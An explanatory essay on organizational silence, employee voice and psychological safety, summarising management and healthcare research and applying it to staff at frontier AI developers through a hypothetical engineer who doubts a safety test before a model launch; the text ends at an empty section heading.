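# Organizational silence and psychological safety in mission-driven companies, with the case of frontier AI developers

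## What silence, voice and psychological safety mean

Organizational silence is a pattern in which many members of an organization see a problem and keep it from the people who could fix it. Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that its members can ask questions, admit errors and object without being punished or humiliated. Researchers in management and psychology have studied both since about 2000, mostly in hospitals, factories, offices and cockpits. Both issues now arise at companies that build advanced artificial intelligence. Some employees of these companies resigned in 2026 with public warnings about safety.

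Suppose an engineer at such a company is three days from the launch of a new model. Her team has tested whether the model would help a user carry out a cyberattack, and the score was low enough for the launch to go ahead. She then reads the transcripts and notices that many of the runs ended early. She suspects a fault in the test software, which would mean the low score is very weak evidence that the model is safe. She can't prove it, and checking would take a week. Her manager has already told the executives that the result is clean. She also believes in the company's mission, and a delay would hurt it. She can raise her doubt at tomorrow's review or say nothing.

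### Voice and silence

If she raises it, researchers call that employee voice, which means sharing a problem, concern or idea at work with someone who could act on it, when the job does not strictly require doing so. If she deliberately withholds it, that is employee silence. *Silence in Organizations* (Knoll, 2021), a review of the field, defines silence as withholding one's genuine assessment of a situation from people who seem able to change it. The definition comes from Craig Pinder and Karen Harlos, who began studying silence while trying to understand harassment and abuse in the Canadian military.

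Under this definition, an engineer who noticed nothing odd in the transcripts is not silent, since she has nothing to withhold. An engineer who has doubts but tells the reviewers "looks fine to me" is silent, although she spoke. An engineer who shares her doubts only with a friend on another team is also silent if the friend can do nothing about them.

An employee can be silent and speak up at the same time. She might propose a better test for the next AI model without mentioning that the current test is faulty, and a colleague would still consider her outspoken. Lainidi, Kheddache Jendeby and colleagues (2023) make this point in *An integrative systematic review of employee silence and voice in healthcare*, after reviewing 76 studies of about 122,000 healthcare workers. They also question the usual condition that voice is discretionary, meaning that the employee is free to speak or not.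 For a nurse who knows of a medication error, keeping quiet has ethical and legal consequences, so "discretionary" doesn't fit the choice well. An engineer who tests AI models for danger is in a similar position. Her job obliges her to run the test and report the score. Much of what matters in safety work starts as a hunch, but it is much less clear whether her job obliges her to report a hunch about the software.

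Now suppose that nine of the twelve people at the review have such a doubt and none of them mentions it. Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken, management scholars at New York University, coined the term organizational silence in 2000 for cases like this, where withholding is the normal response and no longer one person's choice. *Sounds of Silence*, a short version of their original article, traces it to a shared perception that speaking up is dangerous, futile, or both. It cites a trade-magazine survey of 845 line managers in which only 29 percent of first-level supervisors thought their organization encouraged people to express opinions openly. The survey measured perceived encouragement, and a supervisor who feels discouraged may speak anyway, but it gives some idea of how common the perception was.

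Executives have trouble noticing organizational silence because they see only a review at which nobody objected. Morrison and Milliken argue that top managers may mistake this silence for consensus, and that even asking directly for feedback may not help, because employees filter out bad news before they answer.

### Suggestions, warnings and whistleblowing

Jian Liang, Crystal Farh and Jiing-Lih Farh distinguish between promotive and prohibitive voice. Promotive voice offers an idea for improvement, such as "we could make this test faster." Prohibitive voice points to a practice, incident or behavior that is doing harm, such as "this test is broken and we are about to rely on it." Promotive voice is much easier to use with a manager. According to a summary of their reasoning by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2013), listeners recognize the good intention behind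 a suggestion fairly readily, while a warning can make them defensive and sound to them like complaining or cynicism.

They also surveyed 239 employees and their supervisors in China to study what moves people to speak. Of the three motives they measured, psychological safety predicted warnings most strongly. Feeling a duty to bring about constructive change strongly predicted suggestions. The result fits the idea that warnings carry more risk for the speaker than suggestions do, though it does not show how the supervisors reacted. It also means that a company can receive many suggestions and still not hear about the broken test.

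Whistleblowing, by contrast, means disclosing wrongdoing to someone able to act on it, often outside the company, such as a regulator or a journalist. The engineer who tells her manager about a possible software fault is not a whistleblower, because so far nobody has done anything wrong. She would become one if the company confirmed the fault and published the score anyway, and she then took the evidence to a regulator.

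Scholars disagree about whether external whistleblowing is a form of voice. Morrison, in a 2022 review, limited the term to informal messages sent upward inside an organization and excluded external whistleblowing, according to The Field Guide's *Employee Voice and Silence*, part of an online digest of the research. Knoll includes it, following the economist Albert Hirschman, who counted any attempt to challenge the status quo as voice. The narrower definition is more useful here because an employee who goes to a journalist has often tried her manager first, and separate words help distinguish the two steps.

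### What psychological safety is, and what people mistake it for

The standard definition of psychological safety is a shared belief that the team is "safe for interpersonal risk taking." It comes from *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999), a study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company. The risks Edmondson had in mind are small and familiar, such as admitting an error or asking for help, which may make a person look incompetent, including to whoever decides on promotions.

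Psychological safety is a belief that a team shares, so one confident member does not make a team safe. It can differ between teams in the same organization. In an earlier study of hospital units, Edmondson heard one nurse explain that because the drugs were so toxic, "you're never afraid to tell the Nurse Manager" about a mistake. A nurse on another unit of the same hospital told her, "You get put on trial!" Both nurses were describing what they took to be normal. A large AI developer may also have many different team cultures, so a judgment about the company as a whole may not hold for every team.

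Edmondson distinguished psychological safety from closeness, permissiveness and constant good cheer. A close-knit team is not necessarily a safe one, since people who value their closeness may be less willing to disagree.

Since then the term "psychological safety" has become popular with managers, and its meaning has drifted. Edmondson and Michaela Kerrissey, a management scholar at Harvard, wrote an article in 2025 to correct misunderstandings of it. As Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Debunking misconceptions about workplace psychological safety* recounts, they say that psychological safety does not mean being nice, and they expect candid debate to be uncomfortable. They also say that it does not protect anyone from layoffs or require leaders to agree with what they hear, and that leaders can still hold people accountable for poor work.

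For the engineer, a safe team is one where she can bring up the transcripts, even if her manager answers that her analysis is thin or launches on schedule after hearing her out. The team is not safe if the manager mocks her in front of the others or leaves her off the next project for bringing them up. A manager who thanks people for their warnings but never acts on them punishes no one, yet people will still stop warning him. Psychological safety covers the danger in Morrison and Milliken's description but largely leaves out the futility.

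The 2025 article uses Google's 2023 layoffs as an example. Some employees regarded them as a breach of psychological safety. According to the summary in The Field Guide's *What People Get Wrong About Psychological Safety*, Edmondson and Kerrissey replied that an employee who criticized the layoffs to senior leaders at a town hall was showing that safety existed. This is weak evidence by Edmondson's own definition of safety as a shared belief, because we can learn little from one person's courage in a large meeting about what the others there believed. Edmondson and Kerrissey both disclosed that they had done paid consulting for Google.

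### Companies with a mission

A mission-driven company appeals to a purpose beyond profit to recruit and motivate employees and to justify its decisions, for example when managers ask for long hours or explain why they made an unpopular choice. The definition depends on how the company uses this purpose, so it applies whether or not the founders are sincere.

Three of the leading frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, fit this description well. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Its stated mission is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity," where artificial general intelligence means a system that could match or exceed people at most valuable work. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. Anthropic's stated purpose is the "responsible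 development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity." Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, belongs to Google and grew out of a London laboratory founded in 2010. Its stated mission is "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity." All three also sell products in a very competitive market.

A mission of this kind might make the engineer more likely to speak, though its effect on her choice is not obvious. The stated purpose is for the technology to go well, and a broken safety test bears directly on that. Edmondson and Kerrissey advise leaders who want candor to talk more about the goal and why everyone's input matters. Liang, Farh and Farh found that a felt duty to improve things strengthened the link between psychological safety and both kinds of voice.

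It might also make her less likely to speak. In an ordinary company she would be risking her manager's good opinion. In a mission-driven company she may feel she is also risking something she cares about more than her job, over a doubt she can't prove. Colleagues who share the purpose may also take what she says as disloyalty to it.

### Why silence is hard to observe

Years later, an investigator can find an email the engineer sent about the test, but not one she wrote and deleted. Researchers who study silence therefore have to rely on what people say about it afterwards. In *Walking the Plank*, Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2019) point out the paradox of asking people to speak up about whether they remained silent. By their count, 76 percent of academic publications on speaking up about physical hazards relied on such reports. Lainidi and colleagues found the same heavy reliance in healthcare,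 mostly in studies that questioned people only once.

To test how far the reports could be trusted, Noort and colleagues staged a situation where they could observe the behavior directly. In the last of three versions, 75 people, nearly all students, came to a laboratory for what they believed was a study of creativity. Their task was to judge ideas for using a wooden plank with a stated maximum load of 30 kilograms. One idea was to use it as a footbridge, and a research assistant who clearly weighed more than 30 kilograms prepared to walk across it. The plank was actually strong enough to hold the assistant. The researchers recorded whether each participant said anything to prevent the crossing, then used a questionnaire to ask whether the participant had been concerned and had spoken up.

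Of the 51 participants who reported a concern, 26 had voiced it. Of the 24 who reported none, 7 had objected anyway. Nineteen percent of all participants misreported what they had just done. In the previous version, 23 percent did, more often by claiming to have spoken when they had not. In the first version, the researchers also asked participants to rate themselves on three statements adapted from Liang, Farh and Farh's scale for warnings. These ratings were unrelated to whether a person had warned anyone.

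The setting was artificial, and no participant's career was at stake. Workers asked about a year of meetings are also answering a different sort of question. Still, if about one person in five misreports a single, recent, fairly memorable act, survey figures on speaking up should be given wide margins of error. The experiment also relied partly on self-report, because the researchers had to ask silent people whether they had been worried. The same problem arises in a launch review where nobody speaks, since people with no doubts and people hiding their doubts look alike.

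Cockpit voice recorders provide a rare direct record of whether people spoke up, and the recordings show why we shouldn't assume silence whenever something goes wrong. Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021), in *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, coded transcripts from 172 accidents, more than 14,000 turns of conversation in all. Crew members had spoken up about a hazard in all but two of the accidents. Two years earlier, the same researchers had repeated an estimate that silence plays a part in a quarter of aviation accidents. Both figures can be right, because one pilot may speak while another holds back, and a recorder picks up only the first. The transcripts cover only accidents, so they cannot show how often a spoken warning prevented one. Inquiries into failures of medical care have also found, according to Lainidi and colleagues, that staff had often raised the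 problem but nobody acted until the disaster.

No comparable recording of launch meetings at AI developers is open to researchers. What they and the public have is indirect, and each kind of evidence misses something different:

- theoretical models, in which scholars reason out what conditions ought to produce silence, and which need other evidence to show that they do;
- interviews, where employees give their reasons in their own words, as they remember them and as far as they are willing to tell a stranger;
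- surveys, good for comparing many teams, but usually built on people's accounts of themselves at a single moment, which makes cause and effect hard to separate;
- experiments, in which researchers can watch people choose and can establish causes, among participants who have little to lose;
- accident inquiries, where investigators can compel documents and testimony about a real decision, nearly always one that ended badly;
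- testimony from current staff, who know the place best and still depend on it for their pay;
- resignation statements, by people who are freer to talk and who are, by definition, not the ones who found reason to stay;
- dismissal records and exit agreements, from which an outsider can learn what a company did to a critic or asked of one, though seldom why;
- open letters, which put names and numbers to a shared concern and leave out everyone who agreed and did not dare to sign, along with everyone who simply disagreed.

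## Models and interviews on why employees withhold concerns

*Organizational silence* (Morrison and Milliken, 2000) presents an early and influential model that traces employees' silence to top managers. In this model, top managers' fears and beliefs shape how they run the company, which leads employees to a shared belief that speaking up is pointless or dangerous.

### From managers' fears to employees' silence

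Most people dislike and avoid news that their work is going badly. When they hear it anyway, they often dismiss it as inaccurate or attack the credibility of whoever brought it. Morrison and Milliken think managers may feel this dislike especially strongly because they want to avoid looking weak or incompetent. Managers also tend to find criticism from a subordinate less accurate and more threatening than criticism from a boss.

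Many managers also hold beliefs that they seldom state. One is that employees are self-interested and can't be trusted. Another is that top management knows best about anything important. A third may be that agreement is a sign of a healthy organization and that dissent is harmful.

A manager who believes all this has little reason to ask employees what they think. She keeps decisions at the top, runs few surveys and seeks informal feedback mainly from people who already agree with her. If employees object to a planned change, she assumes the change threatens them personally or they haven't understood it. She may show annoyance without noticing, and she can do all of this without intending to suppress criticism.

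Employees watch how their managers behave and discuss it with each other. Suppose someone objects to a decision and then misses an expected promotion. Her colleagues may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that she missed it because she objected. As the story spreads, people come to believe that the company punishes critics. In the same way, a few ignored suggestions can convince people that management ignores all suggestions. Employees who feel shut out then become less committed and less trusting, which seems to confirm what the managers already believed about them.

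If Morrison and Milliken are right, employees can come to overestimate the danger of speaking up. An outsider who hears that everyone at a company is afraid learns something about what employees believe, but needs other evidence to find out what happened to those who spoke up.

The conditions in which Morrison and Milliken expect silence also include a top team that has worked together for a long time, many layers of hierarchy, and managers who differ from their employees in age, gender or ethnicity. Employees form shared perceptions more easily when they resemble one another, stay for years and depend on each other's work. But Knoll notes that Morrison and Milliken expected less silence in fast-moving industries, where companies need new ideas to keep up. Frontier AI developers work in a fast-moving field, but their teams depend heavily on one another, so it is hard to derive a clear prediction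 for them from the model.

It is also hard to say how well the whole sequence holds up, because most later researchers studied individuals and teams. In 2021, Knoll still listed testing the organization-level sequence as a gap in the research.

### Fearful, resigned and protective silence

Employees stay silent for different reasons. *Employee silence* (Pinder and Harlos, 2001) distinguishes quiescence from acquiescence. A quiescent employee knows that something is wrong but keeps quiet out of fear, and is uncomfortable doing so. An acquiescent employee has given up and no longer expects anything she says to matter. *Conceptualizing Employee Silence and Employee Voice as Multidimensional Constructs* (Van Dyne, Ang and Botero, 2003) keeps both types, calling the fearful one defensive silence, and adds prosocial silence, in which people withhold information to protect someone else or the organization.

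The engineer with doubts about the safety test could be silent for any of these reasons. Her silence is fearful if she expects her manager to hold the doubt against her. It is resigned if she has seen earlier launches go ahead over similar objections and sees no point in raising another. It is protective if she doesn't want to embarrass her manager, who has already told the executives that the result is clean.

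Protective silence is especially relevant to mission-driven companies because it can come from loyalty and good intentions. Knoll recounts a case study by Leslie Perlow and Nelson Repenning, who followed a start-up from its founding to its closure. The founders disagreed with the new managers they had brought in to help the firm grow, but they kept quiet to protect relationships they thought the firm needed to survive. The firm deteriorated until it closed. The case shows that silence meant to protect a company can harm it, though a single case can't show how common this is.

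Survey evidence suggests that these motives are distinct. In *International Differences in Employee Silence Motives*, Knoll, Götz and colleagues (2021) asked 8,222 employees in 33 countries how often they had stayed silent for each of several reasons. They also asked about a selfish motive, such as keeping a knowledge advantage or avoiding extra work. A model with four separate but correlated motives fitted the answers better than one with a single general tendency to keep quiet. In countries where people more readily accept large differences in power, employees reported more resigned silence but not more fearful silence, so deference to a hierarchy may keep people quiet even when they aren't afraid of it. However, the samples were not representative of their countries, and the country comparison used only some of them.

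The right response to silence depends on the employee's motive. A credible promise not to retaliate may help a fearful employee, but it gives a resigned one no reason to think anyone will listen. Yet managers can't easily tell the two apart. Van Dyne and colleagues argued that observers are more likely to misjudge people's motives for silence than their motives for speaking, because silence offers fewer clues. According to IESE Insight, a business-school publication, one attitude that discourages employees from speaking is managers' assumption that a lack of complaints means everyone identifies with the company's mission.

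### What forty employees didn't tell their bosses

Three years after Morrison and Milliken published the original model, they and Hewlin interviewed 40 full-time employees about why they had kept quiet, for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003). Each interview lasted 25 to 45 minutes. All the employees were studying part-time for a business degree at a large urban university. They worked in industries such as finance, consulting, advertising and pharmaceuticals, and had been in their current jobs for four years on average.

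Thirty-four of the 40 interviewees, or 85 percent, recalled at least one important concern they had felt unable to raise with someone above them. However, about half said they generally felt comfortable speaking up, while 23 percent said they did not. The rest could speak only to certain people or about certain issues.

The most common subject that employees kept silent about was the competence or performance of a colleague or supervisor, which 37.5 percent of interviewees mentioned. Problems with how the organization worked, or ideas for improving it, came up in 35 percent of interviews, pay in 27.5 percent, and disagreement with company policies or decisions in 22.5 percent. Ethical or fairness issues and concerns about the person's own career each came up in 20 percent. Smaller shares mentioned harassment or abuse and conflicts with coworkers.

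Some of these concerns resemble the engineer's. A man at a nonprofit said that he and his colleagues usually kept quiet in front of project directors about "holes in the research process." Another man, at a financial firm, wanted to object to the way his company was pushing out a coworker and felt morally obliged to act, but he said that "in the end, I did nothing."

Most people gave more than one reason for their silence. The percentages convert to these numbers of people:

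| Reason for silence | Share | People out of 40 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Own inexperience, short tenure or low rank | 32.5% | 13 |
| Fear of a negative label, such as "troublemaker" | 30% | 12 |
| Hierarchical or unsupportive organization | 30% | 12 |
| Fear of damaging a relationship | 27.5% | 11 |
| Speaking up would make no difference | 25% | 10 |
| Fear of retaliation, such as losing a job or promotion | 22.5% | 9 |
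| Concern about harming someone else | 20% | 8 |
| Poor relationship with supervisor | 20% | 8 |

Milliken and colleagues separate employees' fears and beliefs about what would happen if they spoke up from background conditions such as inexperience. The fear of being labeled negatively ranks first only among the fears and beliefs. They argue that people fear a label because of its consequences. Once colleagues see someone as a troublemaker, they trust her less, hear even her ordinary questions as attempts to cause trouble, and may leave her out of important discussions. She then finds it harder to get their cooperation, which hurts her work and career. This can happen without any manager deciding to punish her. One woman at a consulting firm worried less about promotion than about whether she would "become an outcast in the family."

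The exact ranking is uncertain, because only three people separate the fear of a label from the fear of retaliation, and a few different volunteers could have reversed their order. The employees were also fairly young and inexperienced, which may help explain why inexperience ranks first. They knew before volunteering that the study was about speaking to superiors, and people with a story to tell may have been more likely to take part. But Milliken and colleagues suspect that the interviews understate silence, because business students like to think of themselves as people who speak up.

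Employees may also remember what they feared without knowing what actually stopped them from speaking, and they can't know what would have happened if they had spoken. The interviews are good evidence that these reasons exist and that ordinary employees recognize them, but they are poor evidence of how common each reason is and can't establish whether the fears were justified.

Later work gives more direct support to the interviewees who blamed their low rank. Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan ran a laboratory experiment and two surveys, including one of healthcare workers. *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up*, by Morrison and See, reports that a sense of powerlessness played a key role in whether people withheld concerns.

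### Weighing the risk of speaking up

Milliken and colleagues compare the decision to stay silent to an expected-utility calculation, in which a person weighs each possible outcome by how likely she thinks it is. In a simple version, she speaks if

(chance of change × benefit) > (chance of punishment × cost).

As an invented example, suppose the engineer sees a 5 percent chance that speaking up will change the launch decision, and she values that change at 100 points. She also sees a 10 percent chance of punishment, which she counts as a loss of 80 points. Speaking up has an expected benefit of 5 points and an expected loss of 8, so she stays silent.

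Now suppose she believes deeply in the company's mission, so preventing a dangerous launch is worth 200 points to her. The expected benefit of speaking rises to 10, which is more than the expected loss of 8, and she speaks. But the mission may also make punishment worse. If her colleagues are her friends and the work gives her life meaning, punishment could take away her sense of belonging as well as her job. If this doubles the loss from punishment to 160, the expected loss becomes 16 and she is silent again.

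More generally, if the mission multiplies the benefit by *b* and the cost by *c*, she speaks when 5*b* is greater than 8*c*, which means *b* must be more than 1.6 times *c*. If the mission doubles the benefit, she still speaks as long as the cost rises by less than a quarter. Theory alone therefore can't settle whether a mission makes employees more or less likely to speak, and only studies of real employees can show how much it changes the benefit and the cost.

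A mission could also change the probabilities. Executives who take the mission seriously might be more willing to delay a launch over a safety concern. If this doubled the chance that speaking up leads to a change, from 5 to 10 percent, it would have the same effect as doubling the benefit. But colleagues who see criticism as disloyal would raise the chance that the employee is punished.

The three motives for silence also fit into this calculation. A fearful employee expects speaking up to do her serious harm. A resigned employee puts the chance of change near zero. If she puts it at exactly zero, the expected benefit of speaking is also zero, so she stays silent however important the mission is. A protective employee counts harm to other people among the drawbacks of speaking.

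Fear can distort this calculation. Milliken and colleagues point out that frightened people more easily recall information that matches their fear, and so may overestimate the danger. Some people skip the calculation and follow unwritten rules about when speaking up is proper. The simple formula also leaves out the harm that silence does to the person who keeps quiet. Knoll cites a longitudinal study in which employees who kept quiet out of fear or resignation later showed symptoms of burnout. If the engineer expected 4 points of guilt and worry from staying silent, speaking would win by 9 to 8, even without any effect from the mission.

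*Distinguishing voice and silence at work*, a meta-analysis, found that how much employees speak up is largely independent of how much they withhold, which is evidence against treating speech and silence as two sides of a single choice. Believing that one can make a difference was more closely related to speaking up, while psychological safety was more closely related to withholding. An employee decides whether to speak up many times a year, so she may often raise problems she thinks she can fix while still hiding the ones that frighten her. At AI developers, removing the danger of speaking might therefore reduce silence without producing many more warnings, unless employees also think that warnings can change a decision.

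### Why ten witnesses may be no better than one

A company needs only one of the people who know about a problem to tell someone who can act. Suppose ten people know about the faulty test and each independently has a 10 percent chance of raising it. The chance that all ten stay silent is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, so the chance that at least one speaks is about 65 percent. With twenty people, it rises to about 88 percent.

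This result depends on the witnesses deciding independently, which people in a meeting rarely do. When nobody objects at the launch review, the engineer may assume that the others have looked at the transcripts and found nothing wrong. She becomes less sure of her doubt and sees less chance of changing the decision. She also expects to stand alone, which makes speaking riskier. Her colleagues may be drawing the same conclusion from her silence. If this cuts each person's chance of speaking from 10 to 5 percent, the chance that anyone speaks falls from 65 to 40 percent. At 2 percent each, it falls to 18 percent. In the extreme case, everyone copies one senior colleague's reaction, and a concern is no more likely to be raised with ten witnesses than with one.

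The political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann described a similar process in public opinion, which she called the spiral of silence. In Knoll's summary, people look around to see which opinion is dominant and keep quiet if theirs is not. Their view then becomes less visible, which discourages others who share it from speaking up.

But people may also keep quiet when they know that others share their concern. Of the 34 interviewees who had felt unable to raise something, 26 suggested that coworkers knew about the same issue and were uncomfortable raising it too, so they are unlikely to have mistaken their coworkers' silence for agreement.

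Hussain, Shu and colleagues (2019) propose in *The voice bystander effect* that the more employees know about a problem, the less responsible each one feels for reporting it. They expected the effect to be strongest when a person's coworkers get on well with the manager, since those coworkers could easily raise the problem themselves. The researchers surveyed 132 employees and their managers at a large electronics company, then ran experiments with 163 undergraduates and 440 working adults. According to Maryland Smith's *The Science of Open Secrets at Work* (2019), people in all three studies were less willing to speak about widely known problems, even after the researchers accounted for whether participants thought speaking up was safe and would make a difference.

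This could cancel the advantage of having more witnesses. If twenty people know about the faulty test and each has a 3 percent chance of speaking, the chance that at least one does is about 46 percent, compared with about 65 percent for ten people who each have a 10 percent chance. The studies found that each person becomes less willing to speak as more people find out, but whether the company becomes less likely to hear about the problem depends on how steeply that willingness falls.

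People can also encourage each other to speak. Knoll describes research on minority influence in which one person who keeps disagreeing, with no obvious selfish motive, leads others to ask why. People who privately shared the doubt may then admit it. If the engineer mentions the transcripts at the review, she may find that several colleagues had noticed the same thing.

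## Surveys of psychological safety and speaking up

Surveys can show whether people who feel safer also behave differently. One of the best-known findings in this research, from *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996), surprised Amy Edmondson, who had set out to show that hospital units with better leaders and working relationships make fewer drug errors.

### Why better-run hospital units reported more errors

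Edmondson studied eight units in two teaching hospitals. For six months, medical investigators looked for drug errors by reading patients' charts, visiting the units and collecting confidential reports from staff. Meanwhile, 159 nurses, doctors and pharmacists answered a survey about their unit and its nurse manager.

The better-run units had more detected errors. Rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient-days, and their correlation with staff ratings of the nurse manager's coaching was 0.74 (0 means two measures are unrelated, and 1 means they rise together perfectly). The pattern remained when Edmondson accounted for the severity of patients' illness, which might otherwise have explained it.

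She argued that the number of detected errors depends both on how many errors people make and on how willing they are to report them. Two other results support this. For errors known only from voluntary reports, the correlation with coaching was 0.79. For errors that also showed up in the charts, it was only 0.31, which could easily be chance in a sample of eight units. A second researcher, who knew neither the error rates nor the survey answers, observed each unit and ranked all eight by how openly staff discussed mistakes. The ranking closely matched the error rates for all but one unit.

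The two nurses quoted earlier, one unafraid to report a mistake and one who spoke of being "put on trial," worked in units from this study. *Secret Errors Kill*, in Harvard Magazine, reports that nurse managers in the open units often wore scrubs and talked about their own mistakes, while managers in the punitive units tended to wear business suits.

A count of error reports can mislead. Suppose one hospital unit makes 20 errors and reports 80 percent of them, while another makes 40 and reports 20 percent. The hospital receives 16 reports from the first and 8 from the second, so the second looks twice as safe even though it makes twice as many errors.

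Edmondson could not tell how many errors each unit actually made, so her data don't show that open units make fewer. Vogus and Sutcliffe surveyed 1,685 nurses in 125 units in 2007 and found that units with better safety practices had fewer reported medication errors, so a high number of reported errors isn't always a good sign.

An AI developer that receives few internal safety reports faces the same ambiguity. To resolve it, the company needs a way to find problems that doesn't depend on staff volunteering them. For example, it could ask people outside the engineer's team to reread a random sample of test transcripts, then compare the faults they find with those her team reported.

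### How Edmondson measured safety in 51 teams

Most researchers still use the psychological safety survey introduced in Edmondson's 1999 study. The teams she studied worked for an office furniture manufacturer with about 5,000 employees, and included sales, production, management and product development teams. Some summaries wrongly place the study in a hospital.

Team members rated seven statements on a scale from "very inaccurate" to "very accurate." Four of the statements describe a safe team:

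- members can bring up problems and tough issues;
- it is safe to take a risk;
- nobody would deliberately undermine the respondent's efforts;
- the team values and uses the respondent's skills.

The other three describe an unsafe one, so agreeing with them lowers the score:

- the team often holds mistakes against people;
- members sometimes reject others for being different;
- it is difficult to ask other members for help.

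The survey was answered by 427 people from 51 teams. Differences between teams accounted for about 39 percent of the variation in their ratings of psychological safety, which supports treating it as a belief that team members share. Edmondson also asked managers who received each team's work to rate that work.

Edmondson did not expect safety to improve performance directly, since customers don't benefit from a team's feelings. She expected it to make people more willing to ask for feedback, discuss errors and test assumptions, which she called learning behavior. Learning behavior would then improve the team's work. The correlations fit this account:

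| What she compared | Correlation |
|---|---:|
| Safety and learning behavior, both rated by members | 0.80 |
| Safety rated by members, learning behavior rated by outside managers | 0.60 |
| Learning behavior rated by members, performance rated by outside managers | 0.52 |
| Safety rated by members, performance rated by outside managers | 0.47 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the differences in one measure that the other accounts for. Safety therefore accounted for about 64 percent of the differences in learning behavior when members rated both, and 36 percent when outsiders rated the learning. When Edmondson used safety and learning behavior together to predict performance, only learning behavior still had a clear effect. We would expect this result if safety helps performance through learning.

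Her interviews give examples of this. One product development team spoke to more than a hundred customers and quickly tried out many designs. A member of another team recalled colleagues who wanted to carry out management's assignment without questioning it because they "were worried about getting their hands slapped." That team spent a long time developing ideas it later abandoned.

None of the seven statements covers whether anyone would act on a problem that a member raised. They also concern only the team, while the person the engineer fears may be an executive several levels above it. Her team could therefore score high even if everyone on it were afraid to delay a launch. When interviewees in *Speaking up to higher-ups* (Detert and Treviño, 2010) explained why they saw speaking up as risky or futile, they cited leaders two to five levels above them nearly as often as their immediate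 bosses.

### Managers who welcome input

If fear of managers keeps people quiet, they should speak up more to a manager who clearly welcomes input. *Leadership behavior and employee voice* (Detert and Burris, 2007) tested this in a chain of casual restaurants. The study surveyed 3,149 servers, cooks and hosts about their general manager and how much they spoke up, and followed 223 shift managers for ten months.

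Detert and Burris compared openness (showing interest in employees' ideas and listening to them) with transformational leadership (inspiring people with a vision and encouraging them to work toward it). Both predicted speaking up among the restaurant crews. Among the shift managers, only openness predicted it once the researchers accounted for how much each person had spoken up before. Psychological safety explained part of the effect of openness among the crews and all of it among the shift managers. The distinction is useful for mission-driven companies, whose leaders may be very good at inspiring employees without being good at hearing objections. Detert and Burris suggested that employees can find some transformational behavior confining as well as empowering.

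However, the effects were small. Leaders' behavior explained an additional 6 percent of the differences in speaking up among the crews and 2 percent among the shift managers. Detert and Burris thought they might be larger in other industries, because a restaurant worker who dislikes a manager can easily take a similar job elsewhere. An employee whose skills are useful at only one company has more to lose. It's unclear which case is closer to that of AI developers. Their engineers can often find work at a competitor, but an engineer who believes only her own company will develop AI safely may feel she has nowhere else to go.

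The researchers also warned that having an open-door policy is different from explicitly welcoming what employees bring through the door.

### What 136 samples show together

A single company can be unusual, so researchers also combine studies. *Psychological Safety* (Frazier, Fainshmidt and colleagues, 2017) pooled 136 samples containing more than 22,000 individuals and nearly 5,000 groups. The table gives some of the correlations it reports between psychological safety and other measures, adjusted upward to allow for imprecise survey scales.

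| Measure | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---:|---:|
| Learning behavior | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Sharing information | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Supportive coworkers and organization | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Good relations with leaders | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Task performance | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Speaking up | 0.31 | too few studies |
| Creativity | 0.13 | 0.29 |

Frazier and colleagues estimated a correlation of 0.31 between psychological safety and speaking up, based on eight samples with 4,758 people. This accounts for only about a tenth of the differences in how much people speak up. They defined voice, their term for speaking up, as making suggestions for improvement, so the estimate may not apply equally well to warnings.

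The pooled samples came from 18 countries and territories, so the researchers could check whether psychological safety matters more in some cultures. They divided the samples by uncertainty avoidance, a measure of how threatened people in a society feel by ambiguity. The correlation between psychological safety and learning behavior was 0.77 in high-avoidance countries, such as Germany and Japan, and 0.60 in low-avoidance ones, such as the United States and China. For task performance, the correlations were 0.78 and 0.29, although the first comes from only four samples. People who dislike uncertainty may need more reassurance before they take a risk at work. The lower figures are probably the better guide for American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

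### Why a company can remove fear and still hear little

The link may be weak partly because, as described earlier, psychological safety is tied more closely to silence than to speaking up. *Distinguishing voice and silence at work* (Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, 2021) combined results from 162 papers and found a correlation of only −0.15 between voice and silence. If the two were opposites, the correlation would be close to −1.

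They explain this with a psychological theory in which one mental system moves people toward rewards and another moves them away from threats. People speak up to achieve something, so speaking up should depend mainly on perceived impact, the belief that speaking can change anything. People stay silent to avoid harm, so silence should depend mainly on psychological safety.

The results fit the theory well. Of the differences in voice that the model could predict, perceived impact accounted for 67 percent and psychological safety for 28 percent. Of the predictable differences in silence, safety accounted for 85 percent and impact for 11 percent. The two beliefs leave much of people's behavior unexplained.

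Sherf and colleagues argue that warnings belong with voice rather than silence, even though their purpose is to prevent harm, because a person who gives a warning is taking a risk to achieve something for the group. Their data supported this classification. Liang, Farh and Farh's finding that psychological safety was the strongest predictor of warnings seems to conflict with this, but perceived impact wasn't among the three motives they compared.

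The engineer's earlier calculation shows what this could mean for a company. She expected 5 points of benefit from speaking up and 8 points of loss from punishment. If the company convinced her that nobody would punish her, she would still have to spend a week checking the test software and arguing her case, which she might count as a loss of 6 points. She would stay silent because speaking up wouldn't seem worth the effort. If the chance of changing the launch decision also rose from 5 to 10 percent, the expected benefit would be 10 points, and she would speak up.

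A company that wants to hear about problems therefore has to make it safer to share concerns, which anonymous channels and protection from punishment can do. It also has to show that sharing them is worthwhile, so managers have to act on some of what they hear and tell people when they have done so. An AI developer could, for example, tell staff which launches it delayed because of an employee's doubt and what the extra checks found. Randomized trials can test whether changes like these work.

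Companies should pay attention to what people hold back as well as how often they speak. Silence accounted for 92 percent of the differences in burnout that voice and silence together could predict.

### How far to trust the surveys

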